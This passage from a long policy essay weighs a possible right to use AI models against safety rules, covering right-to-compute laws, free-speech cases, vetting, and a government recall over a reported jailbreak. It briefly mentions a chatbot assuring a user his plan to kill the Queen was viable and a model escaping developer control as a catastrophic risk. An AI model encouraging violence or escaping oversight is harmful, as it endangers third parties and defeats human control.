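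A right to run any model is weakest when judged by the burdens it would impose. Helen's provider would have to keep her glasses working until she had learned to use a replacement, which is expensive but limited. Letting adults use models already on the market places little burden on other people, provided that regulators can still deal with faults and misuse. A right to run any model would impose burdens on people who never agreed to bear them. Nickel asks whether a liberty is essential to people as agents, and whether protecting it would be too burdensome to be worthwhile. A liberty to run a model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus is not essential to people as agents, and protecting it would be too burdensome. The developer also loses most of its power to make the model refuse dangerous requests once the model is on someone else's computer.

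Finally, most countries must be able to implement the right. Most governments could forbid people to take Helen's glasses away, but many could not afford to provide such devices, so a right to receive them would have to begin as a goal in those countries. The same applies to general-purpose AI. A right to run any model is easy to implement, because governments only have to leave people alone, but that does not make it worth having.

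### Relying on existing rights

Nickel's conditions cast more doubt on whether Helen needs a *new* right than on whether she has a good claim. Her advocates can avoid the charge of inflation by relying on rights she already has. Disability rights give her a claim to assistive technology. Freedom of thought protects the woman who drafts at night from punishment for her beliefs, and freedom of expression covers asking a chatbot for information. Property rights protect the phone, the computer and any notes on them. Bublitz recommends this approach for neurotechnology, including in UOC's *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*.

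Tomalty, in *Is There A Human Right To Internet Access?*, uses nationality to show how one right can follow from another. People have not always had nations, so nationality cannot be a right that humans have simply because they are human. But in the modern world a person needs a nationality to get a passport and a passport to move freely, so a legal right to nationality follows from freedom of movement. Tomalty adds that something can help people exercise their rights without becoming a right itself. Shoes make it much easier to move about freely, but it would be odd to declare a human right to shoes.

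A claim that follows from an existing right is usually subject to the same limits. If a person's claim to use a chatbot comes from freedom of expression, a government can restrict it for the reasons that justify restricting expression. This helps anyone worried about dangerous models, because courts already know those reasons, but it will disappoint someone who hoped that a right to AI would be stronger than the rights it came from.

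Existing rights also leave some users with little protection. An ordinary subscriber who lost GPT-4o did not own the model, had no disability that it compensated for, and was dealing with a company rather than a government. She would have to rely mainly on her contract and consumer law. These protections are probably enough for most users, but too little for someone who depends on the system for abilities she cannot get elsewhere.

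This approach leaves the extended mind thesis with a smaller role. Helen can rely on disability law regardless of where her mind ends, but a court would have to interpret the right to mental integrity very broadly to treat damage to her glasses as damage to her mind. Her lawyers should therefore start with disability law and use the extended mind thesis only if that argument fails.

### The comparison with internet access

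The debate about internet access shows how access to a technology can become a plausible candidate for a human right. In 2016 the UN Human Rights Council adopted a non-binding resolution whose central concern, according to Reglitz (2020) in *The human right to free Internet access*, was that rights people have offline must also be protected online. Reglitz thinks this is not enough, and argues for a human right to access itself, free of charge for people who cannot afford it. In *The socio-economic argument for the human right to internet access*, Reglitz adds that people now need the internet to have adequate opportunities to realise their social and economic rights. *The Human Right to Internet Access* defends a similar conclusion against the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, arguing that access enables a right to communicate on which other rights depend.

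Tomalty accepts much of this reasoning. Allowing someone to publish only in one little-read newspaper would violate her freedom of expression, even though she could still express herself somewhere. Keeping her off the internet could also violate it. But in 2017 Tomalty doubted that international law should name a technology that might soon be obsolete. Nine years later, the internet is still here and people depend on it more than ever, so that objection is now much weaker.

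The objection remains a good one against a right to any particular AI model, since providers often replace models. A right to AI in general would last longer, but the comparison with the internet is imperfect. Losing internet access removes a whole means of communication, whereas a person who cannot use one model can often use another. AI systems also carry out tasks in addition to passing on information. Reglitz wants internet access to be unmonitored and uncensored, and a right to AI on the same terms could stop a provider from checking whether a customer was using its model to plan an attack.

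Some recent work argues directly for access to AI. Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, note that the EU's AI Act gives citizens no right of access, and fear that providers will limit use as demand for energy and network capacity grows. To illustrate the scale, they imagine 1.47 billion smartphone users each generating 60 AI requests, or about 88 billion requests in total, every second. This is an extreme case rather than a forecast, since it assumes that everyone reaches peak use at the same moment. Their proposed right is mainly a claim to provision. It would guarantee fair access today, but would itself limit the use of resources for the sake of future generations.

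Crowcroft and colleagues' main moral argument is that companies train AI on knowledge the public produced, so the public should share in the results, as it does through libraries. This argument supports some public benefit from AI, but that benefit could also come through taxes or cheap access to a few good models. They also worry that people who pay for premium AI "borrow" abilities that others spent years acquiring. That worry is in tension with the extended mind thesis, because if the AI is part of its user's mind, the abilities are partly her own.

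*Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) is more cautious. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and asks whether some models will become so basic that excluding people from them violates human rights. It considers deriving a claim to access from existing rights, including the right to information, and cites criticism of new human rights as a reason to be careful.

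*The Right to AI* (2025) argues for a collective power to shape AI, rather than an individual right to use it. This power covers matters including the data developers use, the purposes AI serves and the risks the public will accept. A group with this power could forbid a model that an individual user wanted to keep.

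## Right-to-compute laws and free-speech claims

In April 2025, Montana became the first American state to give individuals and companies a legal claim against government restrictions on their computers and software, when its governor signed the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). Under the act, any government restriction on privately owning or using "computational resources for lawful purposes" must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This test is known as strict scrutiny. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), courts generally reserve it for the most fundamental rights, such as free speech, and the government bears the burden of proof, which is very hard to meet.

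The act defines computational resources as anything, digital or analog, that helps people compute or store, send or use information. That definition covers Helen's glasses and a warehouse full of AI chips, and it might also cover Otto's notebook.

### How Montana's act works

Montana's legislature derived the right to compute from two clauses of the state constitution, one on acquiring and protecting property and one on freedom of expression. The act does not mention thought or the mind. It appears in the Montana Code Annotated as *Right to compute* (2025), in a chapter on state actions that affect private property.

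Some campaigners do appeal to the mind. *Compute is to thought as the printing press was to speech*, on the website Right to Compute, bases the right on freedom of thought and cites Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, calls the computer an "amplification of human cognition" in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). But a tool can amplify someone's thinking without being part of it, so a believer in embedded cognition could agree with Barkley.

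The act's scope is unclear. Its main provision covers government actions that restrict lawful computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression." This could mean that every such restriction is an infringement, or that a challenger must first show that it infringes one of those rights. On the second reading, the act gives challengers little that the state constitution didn't already. The legislature's findings support the first, broader reading, because they apply strict scrutiny to "any restrictions" on lawful computing.

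The words "for lawful purposes" let the legislature narrow the act's protection by criminalizing particular uses. While Montana's lawmakers were debating the act, they were considering a bill to punish people who make or use fabricated sexual images, according to the Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*. If a state makes that a crime, someone who uses an image generator to commit it cannot invoke the act, because the purpose is unlawful. But the act would never restrain the legislature if banning a tool were enough to make every use of it unlawful. A court would therefore probably take "purposes" to mean what the person is trying to do. On that reading, a ban on owning a powerful computer would still face strict scrutiny, but a ban on using one for fraud would not.

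Even on that reading, a later legislature could repeal the act or pass a specific restriction that overrides it. The findings suggest that the state constitution itself contains a right to compute, which would prevent legislators from doing this, but Montana's courts would have to decide whether it does.

The act gives four examples of compelling interests: ensuring that AI-controlled critical infrastructure has a risk-management policy; acting against deception and fraud; protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content; and preventing or ending nuisances that data centres create. Other interests can count too. The original bill, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), limited compelling interests to public health or safety, but the final act dropped that limit. A regulator who wanted to restrict addictive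 AI companions could therefore appeal to children's psychological well-being, which Lawrence lists among the interests that courts already accept, but would still have to show that no milder rule would work.

The Montana bill's main safety requirement became much weaker before it passed. As introduced, the bill required anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a dam or an oil refinery, to be able to return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. They also had to have a plan for running the facility without AI, and to test it. The bill's sponsor, Republican senator Daniel Zolnikov, requested an amendment that replaced these duties with a duty to develop a reasonable risk-management policy after deploying the system, taking recognised standards into account. The new duty applies only if the AI makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential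 decision", which the act does not define.

The same amendment removed the ability to shut down such systems from the listed compelling interests. Montana could still argue for an off switch on public-safety grounds, and would have a strong case for one at a dam, but it could no longer cite the list. Barkley and Chinault, both of the Abundance Institute, say Montana combines a broad liberty with targeted safeguards. That description fits the original bill, but the final act requires a policy without requiring that a human be able to take over.

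For people who depend on AI, the most important limit is that the act binds only state and local government. It does not change federal law or require companies to keep a service running. It protects the use of computational resources by "its owner or invitees", and a chatbot subscriber does not own the servers that run it. At most she is the provider's invitee. She might have a claim if a county ordered the provider to shut her out, but not if the provider itself ended her access. The act would therefore not have helped GPT-4o's users in Montana keep the model.

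No court appears to have ruled under the act so far, so nobody knows which of these readings will prevail.

### The bills in other states

New Hampshire legislators proposed adding the right to the state constitution, but the House rejected the proposal by voice vote on 7 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *NH CACR6*. An ordinary bill, the New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 1124* (2026), resembles Montana's act but also bases the right on privacy, which would suit someone who runs a model at home so that no company can read her notes. A House committee backed it 15 to 0, and the House passed it in March. On 14 May, after a 5 to 0 committee vote, the Senate sent it to interim study instead of passing it, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026). Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026) counts 96 submissions against the bill and 11 in favour.

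The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* (House Bill 392) would protect developing and deploying computing systems as well as owning and using them. It would bind only state agencies and local governments, and expressly exempts the state legislature. A city could not easily ban an AI companion, but the legislature could do so without meeting strict scrutiny under the bill. The bill also lists protecting "minors and vulnerable populations" from harmful AI-generated content as a compelling interest. That could support safety rules for someone like Helen, but would not help her keep her glasses. A House committee approved an amended version in June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the full House has not passed it.

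By May 2026, similar bills had also appeared in South Carolina and Virginia, according to Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026). South Carolina's was still in its first committee in March. An earlier measure in Idaho never got out of committee. Arizona enacted a narrower law in 2025 that, according to MultiState, only stops local governments from restricting an individual's use of computing power at home. It does not protect data centre owners, but it is closer than Montana's act to what someone running a model on their own computer would need.

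Many of these bills share their wording. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation that drafts laws for states to copy, has a model *Right to Compute Act* almost identical to Montana's. ALEC adopted the model in August 2025, four months after Montana's act, so it seems to have based the model on that act.

### Who benefits

Supporters mainly object to needing permission. Barkley and Chinault imagine a family that needs official permission to run a server or an AI model at home because the state considers it too powerful. They want governments to punish harmful conduct rather than restrict computing power. They also fear that limits on privately owned computers would force people to rely on large cloud companies. Zolnikov told the Daily Montanan that he wanted to avoid favouring big technology firms over open-source developers, and to "open the door and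 then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way."

This concern is reasonable for anyone who thinks with a system on her own computer, since a government could ban it even though no company can withdraw it. Both the right to compute and the argument from the extended mind support her against such a ban.

Barkley argues that the right to compute applies existing rights to a new technology and so is not a new right. But governments can ordinarily regulate property, through zoning and building codes for example, without having to meet strict scrutiny. A law that requires strict scrutiny for restrictions on computers therefore adds to their owners' existing rights.

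Critics think large companies will benefit most from right-to-compute laws. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* compares them to "right-to-work" laws, which their backers present as protecting individual freedom. It also notes that right-to-compute laws are spreading while Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI spend billions on AI infrastructure.

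Some of the best evidence for this criticism comes from a supporter of New Hampshire's bill, the Reason Foundation. In its testimony, *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026), the foundation named data-centre moratoriums and "discriminatory energy use regulation" as rules that legislators would have to weigh more carefully. It also asked legislators to narrow the nuisance exception so that a town could not approve a data centre and later call it a nuisance. The week New Hampshire's House passed the bill, it also rejected a one-year pause on new data centres and a separate electricity rate for very large users, according to Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to compute’ bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop*.

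The hearing witnesses listed in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* include the state chamber of commerce and several free-market groups, which supported the bill, and an environmental group, the Alliance for the Great Lakes, which opposed it. No organisation on the list represents patients or disabled people, so the people with the strongest claims under the extended mind thesis seem to have played little part in the debate.

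So far, Montana's act has not visibly stopped local governments from trying to limit data centres. The Flathead Beacon describes support for a one-year moratorium in one county, whose attorney said the county had no power to ban data centres permanently. The Missoula Current reports that Missoula County announced temporary zoning to pause new projects. In Yellowstone County, officials asked a court to rule on whether residents could require voter approval for data centres. News From The States attributes the uncertainty there to a recent Montana Supreme Court decision about wind farms and the limits of county zoning. An owner challenging one of these measures could also try using the act, but would have to deal with its exception for nuisances.

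Data-centre owners will probably still gain the most from such laws. They own far more computing equipment than a household, local rules restrict them more often, and they can afford to sue.

### Computer code as speech

Keith Ammon, who sponsored New Hampshire's bill, defends it by analogy with free speech. In an email quoted by Business NH Magazine, he argues that the bill would protect any combination of logic gates, the basic components of computers, much as the First Amendment protects any combination of letters. But a computer can operate machinery, such as a floodgate, without anyone reading its output, whereas text has no effect until someone reads it.

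American courts have dealt with this difference since the 1990s. When the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, the government treated it as a weapon that required an export licence. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that his source code was expression and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on it, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also treated source code as expression because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order barring a magazine from posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did and not what it expressed.

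A researcher who publishes readable code for training a model therefore has a fairly good claim to protection. Model weights are a harder case because they consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation of anything, although researchers do share them to study how models work. Running a model at home is even harder to describe as the user's speech, unless she is using it to write something.

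### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

A user can instead claim a right to receive what the model produces. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it. The recipients won because of their own rights, whether or not the foreign senders had any. Similarly, a student might have a right to read a chatbot's explanation of a proof even though the chatbot has no right to give it. *Stanley v. Georgia* also supports this claim, since the Court relied on a right to receive information and ideas as well as on privacy at home.

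A court considered this argument in 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. Judge Anne Conway held that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She found that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model qualify. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will rule on the question in this case.

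Her doubt is understandable, but it goes too far if it covers all AI output. A government that forbade chatbots to criticise the president would plainly be trying to control what people read, whatever produced the words. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested a more useful distinction in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. If people at a company decide which messages to remove and use an algorithm to carry out their decision, the result may express their views, but it may not express anyone's if they leave the decision to an AI system. Even then, a reader could have a right to receive the result, because Barrett's distinction concerns the company's right to speak.

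Even if courts treat a chatbot's answers as speech, a ban on the chatbot could survive. Montana passed a ban on TikTok in 2023, two years before its Right to Compute Act, but that ban stalled in court, as Route Fifty recounts. In January 2025, however, the Supreme Court upheld a federal law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech but applied intermediate scrutiny, a more lenient test than Montana's act requires, because Congress was targeting Chinese access to Americans' data, not what people said on the app. A government that banned a model for helping attackers break into computers could similarly argue that it was not targeting ideas.

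Under that test, the government did not have to prove that each TikTok user had an equally good alternative, and it mattered little how heavily any one user relied on the app. But the complaint of a person who has come to think with one particular AI system rests entirely on how heavily they rely on it.

### Limits for minors

Young people have free-speech rights too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. But in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The Court reasoned that states may keep such material from children and that the burden on adults who must prove their age is incidental, so the law had to pass only intermediate scrutiny.

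That reasoning would probably support an age check on a chatbot that offers sexual role-play, but it gives much less support to one on a chatbot that mostly helps with homework. In December 2025 a federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked another state law, which would have required app stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloaded an app. He compared it to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has made a similar objection to a California bill and warned that age checks would invade users' privacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *EFF asks California governor to veto bill*.

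The outcome of these cases depends on what the young person would see and how much trouble the rule causes for adults. Neither has much to do with Lewis, the ten-year-old whose device helps him concentrate. Someone could argue that the device's prompts are information he has a right to receive, but his real loss would be the ability to follow a lesson. A disability law would address that loss directly, and so would a right that protected the device as part of his mind.

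Companies may also influence which chatbots such limits cover. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology firms are trying to write chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their key products. If they succeed, which chatbots are permitted may depend more on the companies' interests than on the needs of the children who use them.

### What each legal basis would protect

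| Basis | What a claimant must show | Whom it binds | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property, as in Montana's act | That she owns or may use a computing resource, and that government restricts its lawful use | State and local government | Owners of large computing facilities |
| Free speech | That the restriction burdens what someone says, publishes or receives | Government at every level | Developers who publish code, and people who seek information |
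| The extended mind | That the system is part of her thinking, and what she would lose without it | Governments, and possibly companies and other people | Users who have come to depend on a system |

A right based on property protects all owners equally, whether they bought a powerful computer yesterday or have kept their memories on one for ten years. This makes the right easy to apply, because a court can check proof of ownership without having to find out how the owner thinks. But it also means that a company with a hundred thousand chips can invoke the right for each of them, although none is part of anybody's mind.

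If the right rested on the extended mind thesis, the warehouse would have no claim of its own, and most casual users would have a weak one. Helen would have a strong claim even if she rented her glasses and the model behind them ran on someone else's servers. But she would need evidence of her dependence, which Montana's act does not require from owners.

The extended-mind basis could also protect the privacy of what a person works out with AI, which neither right-to-compute laws nor free-speech claims reliably do. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that lawyer-client privilege did not cover documents that a fraud defendant had prepared with the chatbot Claude while thinking about his defence, because Claude is not a lawyer and the judge did not regard what the defendant had typed as confidential. If the exchange had been part of the defendant's mind, using it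 against him would look more like making him reveal his thoughts. But prosecutors can often use a suspect's diary too, so American courts would have to change much more than how they treat chatbots.

The property and extended-mind bases can conflict. Suppose Montana required the maker of Helen's glasses to keep its servers running until she had learned to use a replacement. The extended mind thesis would support that rule. The company could object that the rule restricts how it uses its servers, which are its own computational resources. The rule might then have to satisfy strict scrutiny under Montana's Right to Compute Act.

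## What such rights would allow and forbid in AI safety rules

Courts outside the United States seldom use strict scrutiny. When a government limits a right, judges in Europe, Canada and many other places apply a four-step test called proportionality. The restriction must have a legitimate aim, such as preventing injuries. It must be suitable, meaning that it helps achieve that aim, and necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work as well. Finally, what the public gains must be worth what people lose, a step lawyers call balance.

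Suppose Lewis's school wants to ban his device from exams. Finding out what pupils can do unaided is a legitimate aim, and the ban serves that aim if the device can supply answers. But the ban is unnecessary if the school could switch off everything except the prompts that help him concentrate. If nobody can separate the prompts from the answers, the school has to weigh fairness to the other pupils against the harm to Lewis of an exam he cannot properly take.

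The last step is the vaguest, and the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy has tried to make it more exact. In a simplified form of his formula, the weight of a person's claim is

W = (I₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × R₂)

where I₁ is how seriously the restriction interferes with her right, I₂ is how serious the harm would be without the restriction, and R₁ and R₂ are how reliable the evidence is for each. Alexy scores seriousness as 1, 2 or 4 and reliability as 1, ½ or ¼. The claim wins if W is above 1. Switching off Helen's glasses because of a suspected minor fault gives (4 × 1) / (1 × ½) = 8, so she should keep them. Now take a subscriber who could move to another model the same day, and who objects to losing one that plausibly helps people make weapons. Her claim scores (1 × 1) / (4 × ½) = ½, so she loses. Such scores are too crude to settle a close case, but they do give uncertain evidence less weight,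 whichever side relies on it.

Legally, governments must pass the test, but a company that retires a model need not. The same four steps are still a reasonable guide to what the company owes people who depend on the model.

### Harm to other people

Almost every rule for powerful models aims to protect third parties, which is plainly legitimate. Even a companion chatbot can pose a real danger to others, as when Chail's chatbot assured him that his plan to kill the Queen was viable. But a government that wants to restrict a model also needs evidence that the model adds to the danger. A rise in cyberattacks would not be enough by itself, because criminals broke into computers long before they had AI. Officials would have to find out whether the attackers used AI and whether it made them more dangerous.

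Even good evidence that AI helps attackers does not by itself justify restricting the strongest models. If the attackers use cheap open models, whose weights anyone can download, rules for the newest commercial models will not stop them. Better security would also not restrict anyone's thinking, so a government that restricts AI instead has to explain why better security is not enough. It often can, because patients cannot fix a hospital's neglected software themselves, and attackers who work faster leave less time for anyone else to fix it.

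### Duties on developers

California, New York and Illinois have laws regulating the companies that train the largest models, and these laws impose almost nothing on users. California's took effect on 1 January 2026 and New York's will follow on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG. Illinois's will also take effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Those developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and if the incident is of a certain kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a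 model escaping its developer's control.

Developers must also report serious incidents within 72 hours in Illinois and within 15 days in California. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes how California legislators softened an earlier proposal. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) concludes that all three laws focus on transparency and reporting rather than limiting which models companies may develop or release.

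None of this takes a system away from anyone, so the extended mind thesis gives users hardly any claim against it. Users may even benefit, because Illinois requires developers to publish the general restrictions on how people may use each new or substantially modified model, and to give the public a way to contact them. That is a small part of the public register that Bye and Kuhlmann wanted. Incident reports will also give regulators evidence of how dangerous models are, which they need before they can show that any stricter rule is proportionate. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

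The laws could still affect users indirectly. A developer faces penalties if it breaks a promise in its plan to hold back a model above a certain level of risk, so it may release the model late or not at all. Illinois also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. If a company forgot to file, cutting off its customers would punish them for the company's mistake. The law's fine of $1,000 a day is a better remedy because the company pays it.

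A federal law may replace some of these duties. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal that would require large developers to address catastrophic risks and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. Which government imposes such duties matters little to someone who thinks with AI.

### Vetted access and identity checks

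Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limits some of the models' abilities to people it has vetted. Both repairing and exploiting a software weakness start with finding it, so the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks. The company is still trying to mistakenly block fewer honest programmers.

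Under a similar OpenAI scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, the company's models refuse approved defenders less often but still block requests that could lead to real harm.

Vetting of this kind rarely removes part of anyone's mind. Helen, for example, doesn't need her glasses to be able to find flaws in a bank's software. A security tester who had worked line by line with a model for a year would have a serious complaint if a new safeguard stopped her, but vetting gives her a way to get the ability back. Someone who never had that ability has a weaker claim. Both can reasonably demand a quick decision, reasons for a refusal and a chance to appeal.

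Vetting meets the necessity test better than a ban does, because it lets in the people who most need the model. Its main weakness is fairness, since a self-taught tester with no employer may be as honest as a bank's security team but find it harder to prove. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI tries to address this by using objective criteria, including identity checks, so that legitimate users of all sizes can qualify.

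In April 2026, OpenAI planned to extend its scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who passed such checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a move from limiting what models can do towards checking who can use them. An identity check doesn't change the system for anyone who passes, so the objection to it is mostly about privacy. The woman who writes at night about her religious doubts might stop if she had to attach her passport to the account, and discovery might be dangerous in her community.

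Her claim is strong enough to rule out identity checks for all conversation with chatbots, since hardly any of it endangers other people. It is much weaker against a check that applies only when someone asks for dangerous abilities, but that check must also work. If attackers can buy access from people who have already passed, the check burdens honest users and stops few attackers, so providers would also need to look for resold accounts.

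### Recalling a model

A government can also force a company to withdraw a model that people are already using. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not immediately tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. Stan (2026) reports in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that this seems to be the first time Washington has forced a commercial AI product offline.

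Hardly anyone could have integrated Fable 5 into their thinking by then, because Anthropic had launched it only three days earlier and Zhao's suggested minimum for integration is six months. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer could go back to whatever she had used the week before. Her claim was therefore weak. It would have been much stronger if the government had recalled a model she had worked with for two years, overnight and without exceptions.

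Even a weak claim entitles her to a reason, but the order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. In the demonstration it reviewed, the jailbreak revealed only a few minor software weaknesses that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. If that was the whole problem, the recall prevented very little and fails the test of suitability.

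A senior government official gave a different account, saying that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release had led to the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts without the evidence, and a court applying proportionality would first have asked for it.

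Officials later found milder measures. By 27 June they had let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders while Fable 5 stayed restricted (Constantin, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). According to the security news site CyberScoop, the company had agreed to add new guardrails and classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests). So a full recall was not necessary for long, though it may have been defensible for the first few days if the danger was real and the new classifiers did not exist yet.

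The case also shows how one restriction, such as a nationality check, can narrow another. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, its American customers would have kept both models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they now need such checks. But nationality poorly predicts who will misuse a model, and a French nurse who thinks with an AI system loses as much as an American nurse does when she loses access to it.

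### Weights, private computers and training

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful models. The department abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The rule exempted weights that developers had published for anyone to download, but a stricter one could forbid developers to publish the weights of dangerous models.

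A rule against publishing dangerous AI models would take nothing from people who already run a model at home. Someone who wanted a more powerful model would lose access to it, but a less dangerous one can usually search her notes just as well, so her claim is modest. The case for the rule is fairly strong because a developer can no longer vet users, repair a safeguard or recall the model after publication. For some models, a delay might be enough if it gave defenders time to find and fix the weaknesses the model could reveal.

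An order to delete weights that people have already downloaded would be harder to justify. If the extended mind thesis is right, someone who has spent ten years building notes around a local model might lose part of her mind, and the police would have to search her computer to enforce the order. A government could justify such an order only for a model that posed a grave danger in private hands, and it should help her move her notes to a safer model.

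Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight such chips cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an assistant that works with one person's records needs far less computing power. A cap at that level would barely affect anyone's extended mind, though Montana's state government would have to satisfy strict scrutiny to impose it.

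However, if researchers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips, the limit will have to fall to remain useful, and it could eventually cover the machines on which people run their assistants. Those people would then have a strong claim. A government could reduce the conflict by monitoring large training jobs and leaving people free to run existing models.

A halt to training new models would take the least away from people's extended minds, because nobody yet thinks with those models. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe, and strong public support. People would lose future benefits, and the loss could be terrible for some, such as a patient whose illness a better system might have helped to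 cure. But her objection would rest on her medical need, and the extended mind thesis would not strengthen it.

A badly drafted halt could still affect Helen. According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois counts the computing power a developer uses for later changes to a model towards the model's size. If a halt used that definition, it might stop a developer from repairing the large model behind her glasses or adapting it as her dementia progressed. An exemption for maintenance would solve the problem at little risk.

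### A million users

Much can depend on whether a rule requires an identity check or bans a model outright. Suppose a model has 1,000,000 users, ten of whom try to misuse it each year, and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm. An identity check would stop 90 per cent of the attempts, but would also turn away 20,000 honest users who lack the right documents or will not show them. A ban would stop the other 10 per cent as well.

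| Rule | Attempts not stopped each year | Expected serious harms each year | Honest users who lose the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Identity check | 1 | 0.01 | 20,000 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | About 1,000,000 |

The check prevents 0.09 serious harms a year and takes the model from 20,000 people. If we simply add up gains and losses, it is worthwhile when one serious harm is worse than about 222,000 users each losing the model for a year (20,000 / 0.09). Replacing the check with a ban prevents only another 0.01 harms a year and takes the model from another 980,000 people. The ban is worthwhile over the check only if one harm is worse than 98 million users each losing the model for a year (980,000 / 0.01).

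Suppose that a typical user would pay $50 a year to keep the model. The check is then worthwhile if a serious harm costs more than about $11 million, while the ban is worthwhile only if the harm costs more than $4.9 billion. A cyberattack that did a little over $1 billion of damage would be large enough to count as catastrophic in Illinois, but it would justify only the check.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If half the attempts that only the ban would stop moved to another equally capable model, the ban would prevent half as much harm, and the threshold would rise to 196 million users.

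The calculation also treats all users alike. Suppose that 1,000 of them depend on the model as Helen depends on her glasses, and the government exempts them from the ban. If they misuse it no more often than anyone else, they will make one attempt every hundred years and cause one serious harm every ten thousand years. The exemption would therefore keep nearly all the benefit of the ban while sparing the people it would hurt most. But attackers might pretend to be dependent users. If that made misuse in this group a hundred times as common, the exemption would be as dangerous as letting all million users keep the model with an identity check. The government would therefore need some way to check people who claim the exemption.

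### Why a rights theorist may refuse to add

Many defenders of rights would object to adding up the losses of 98 million users at all, because no one person suffers the total. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, getting painful electric shocks, and that rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

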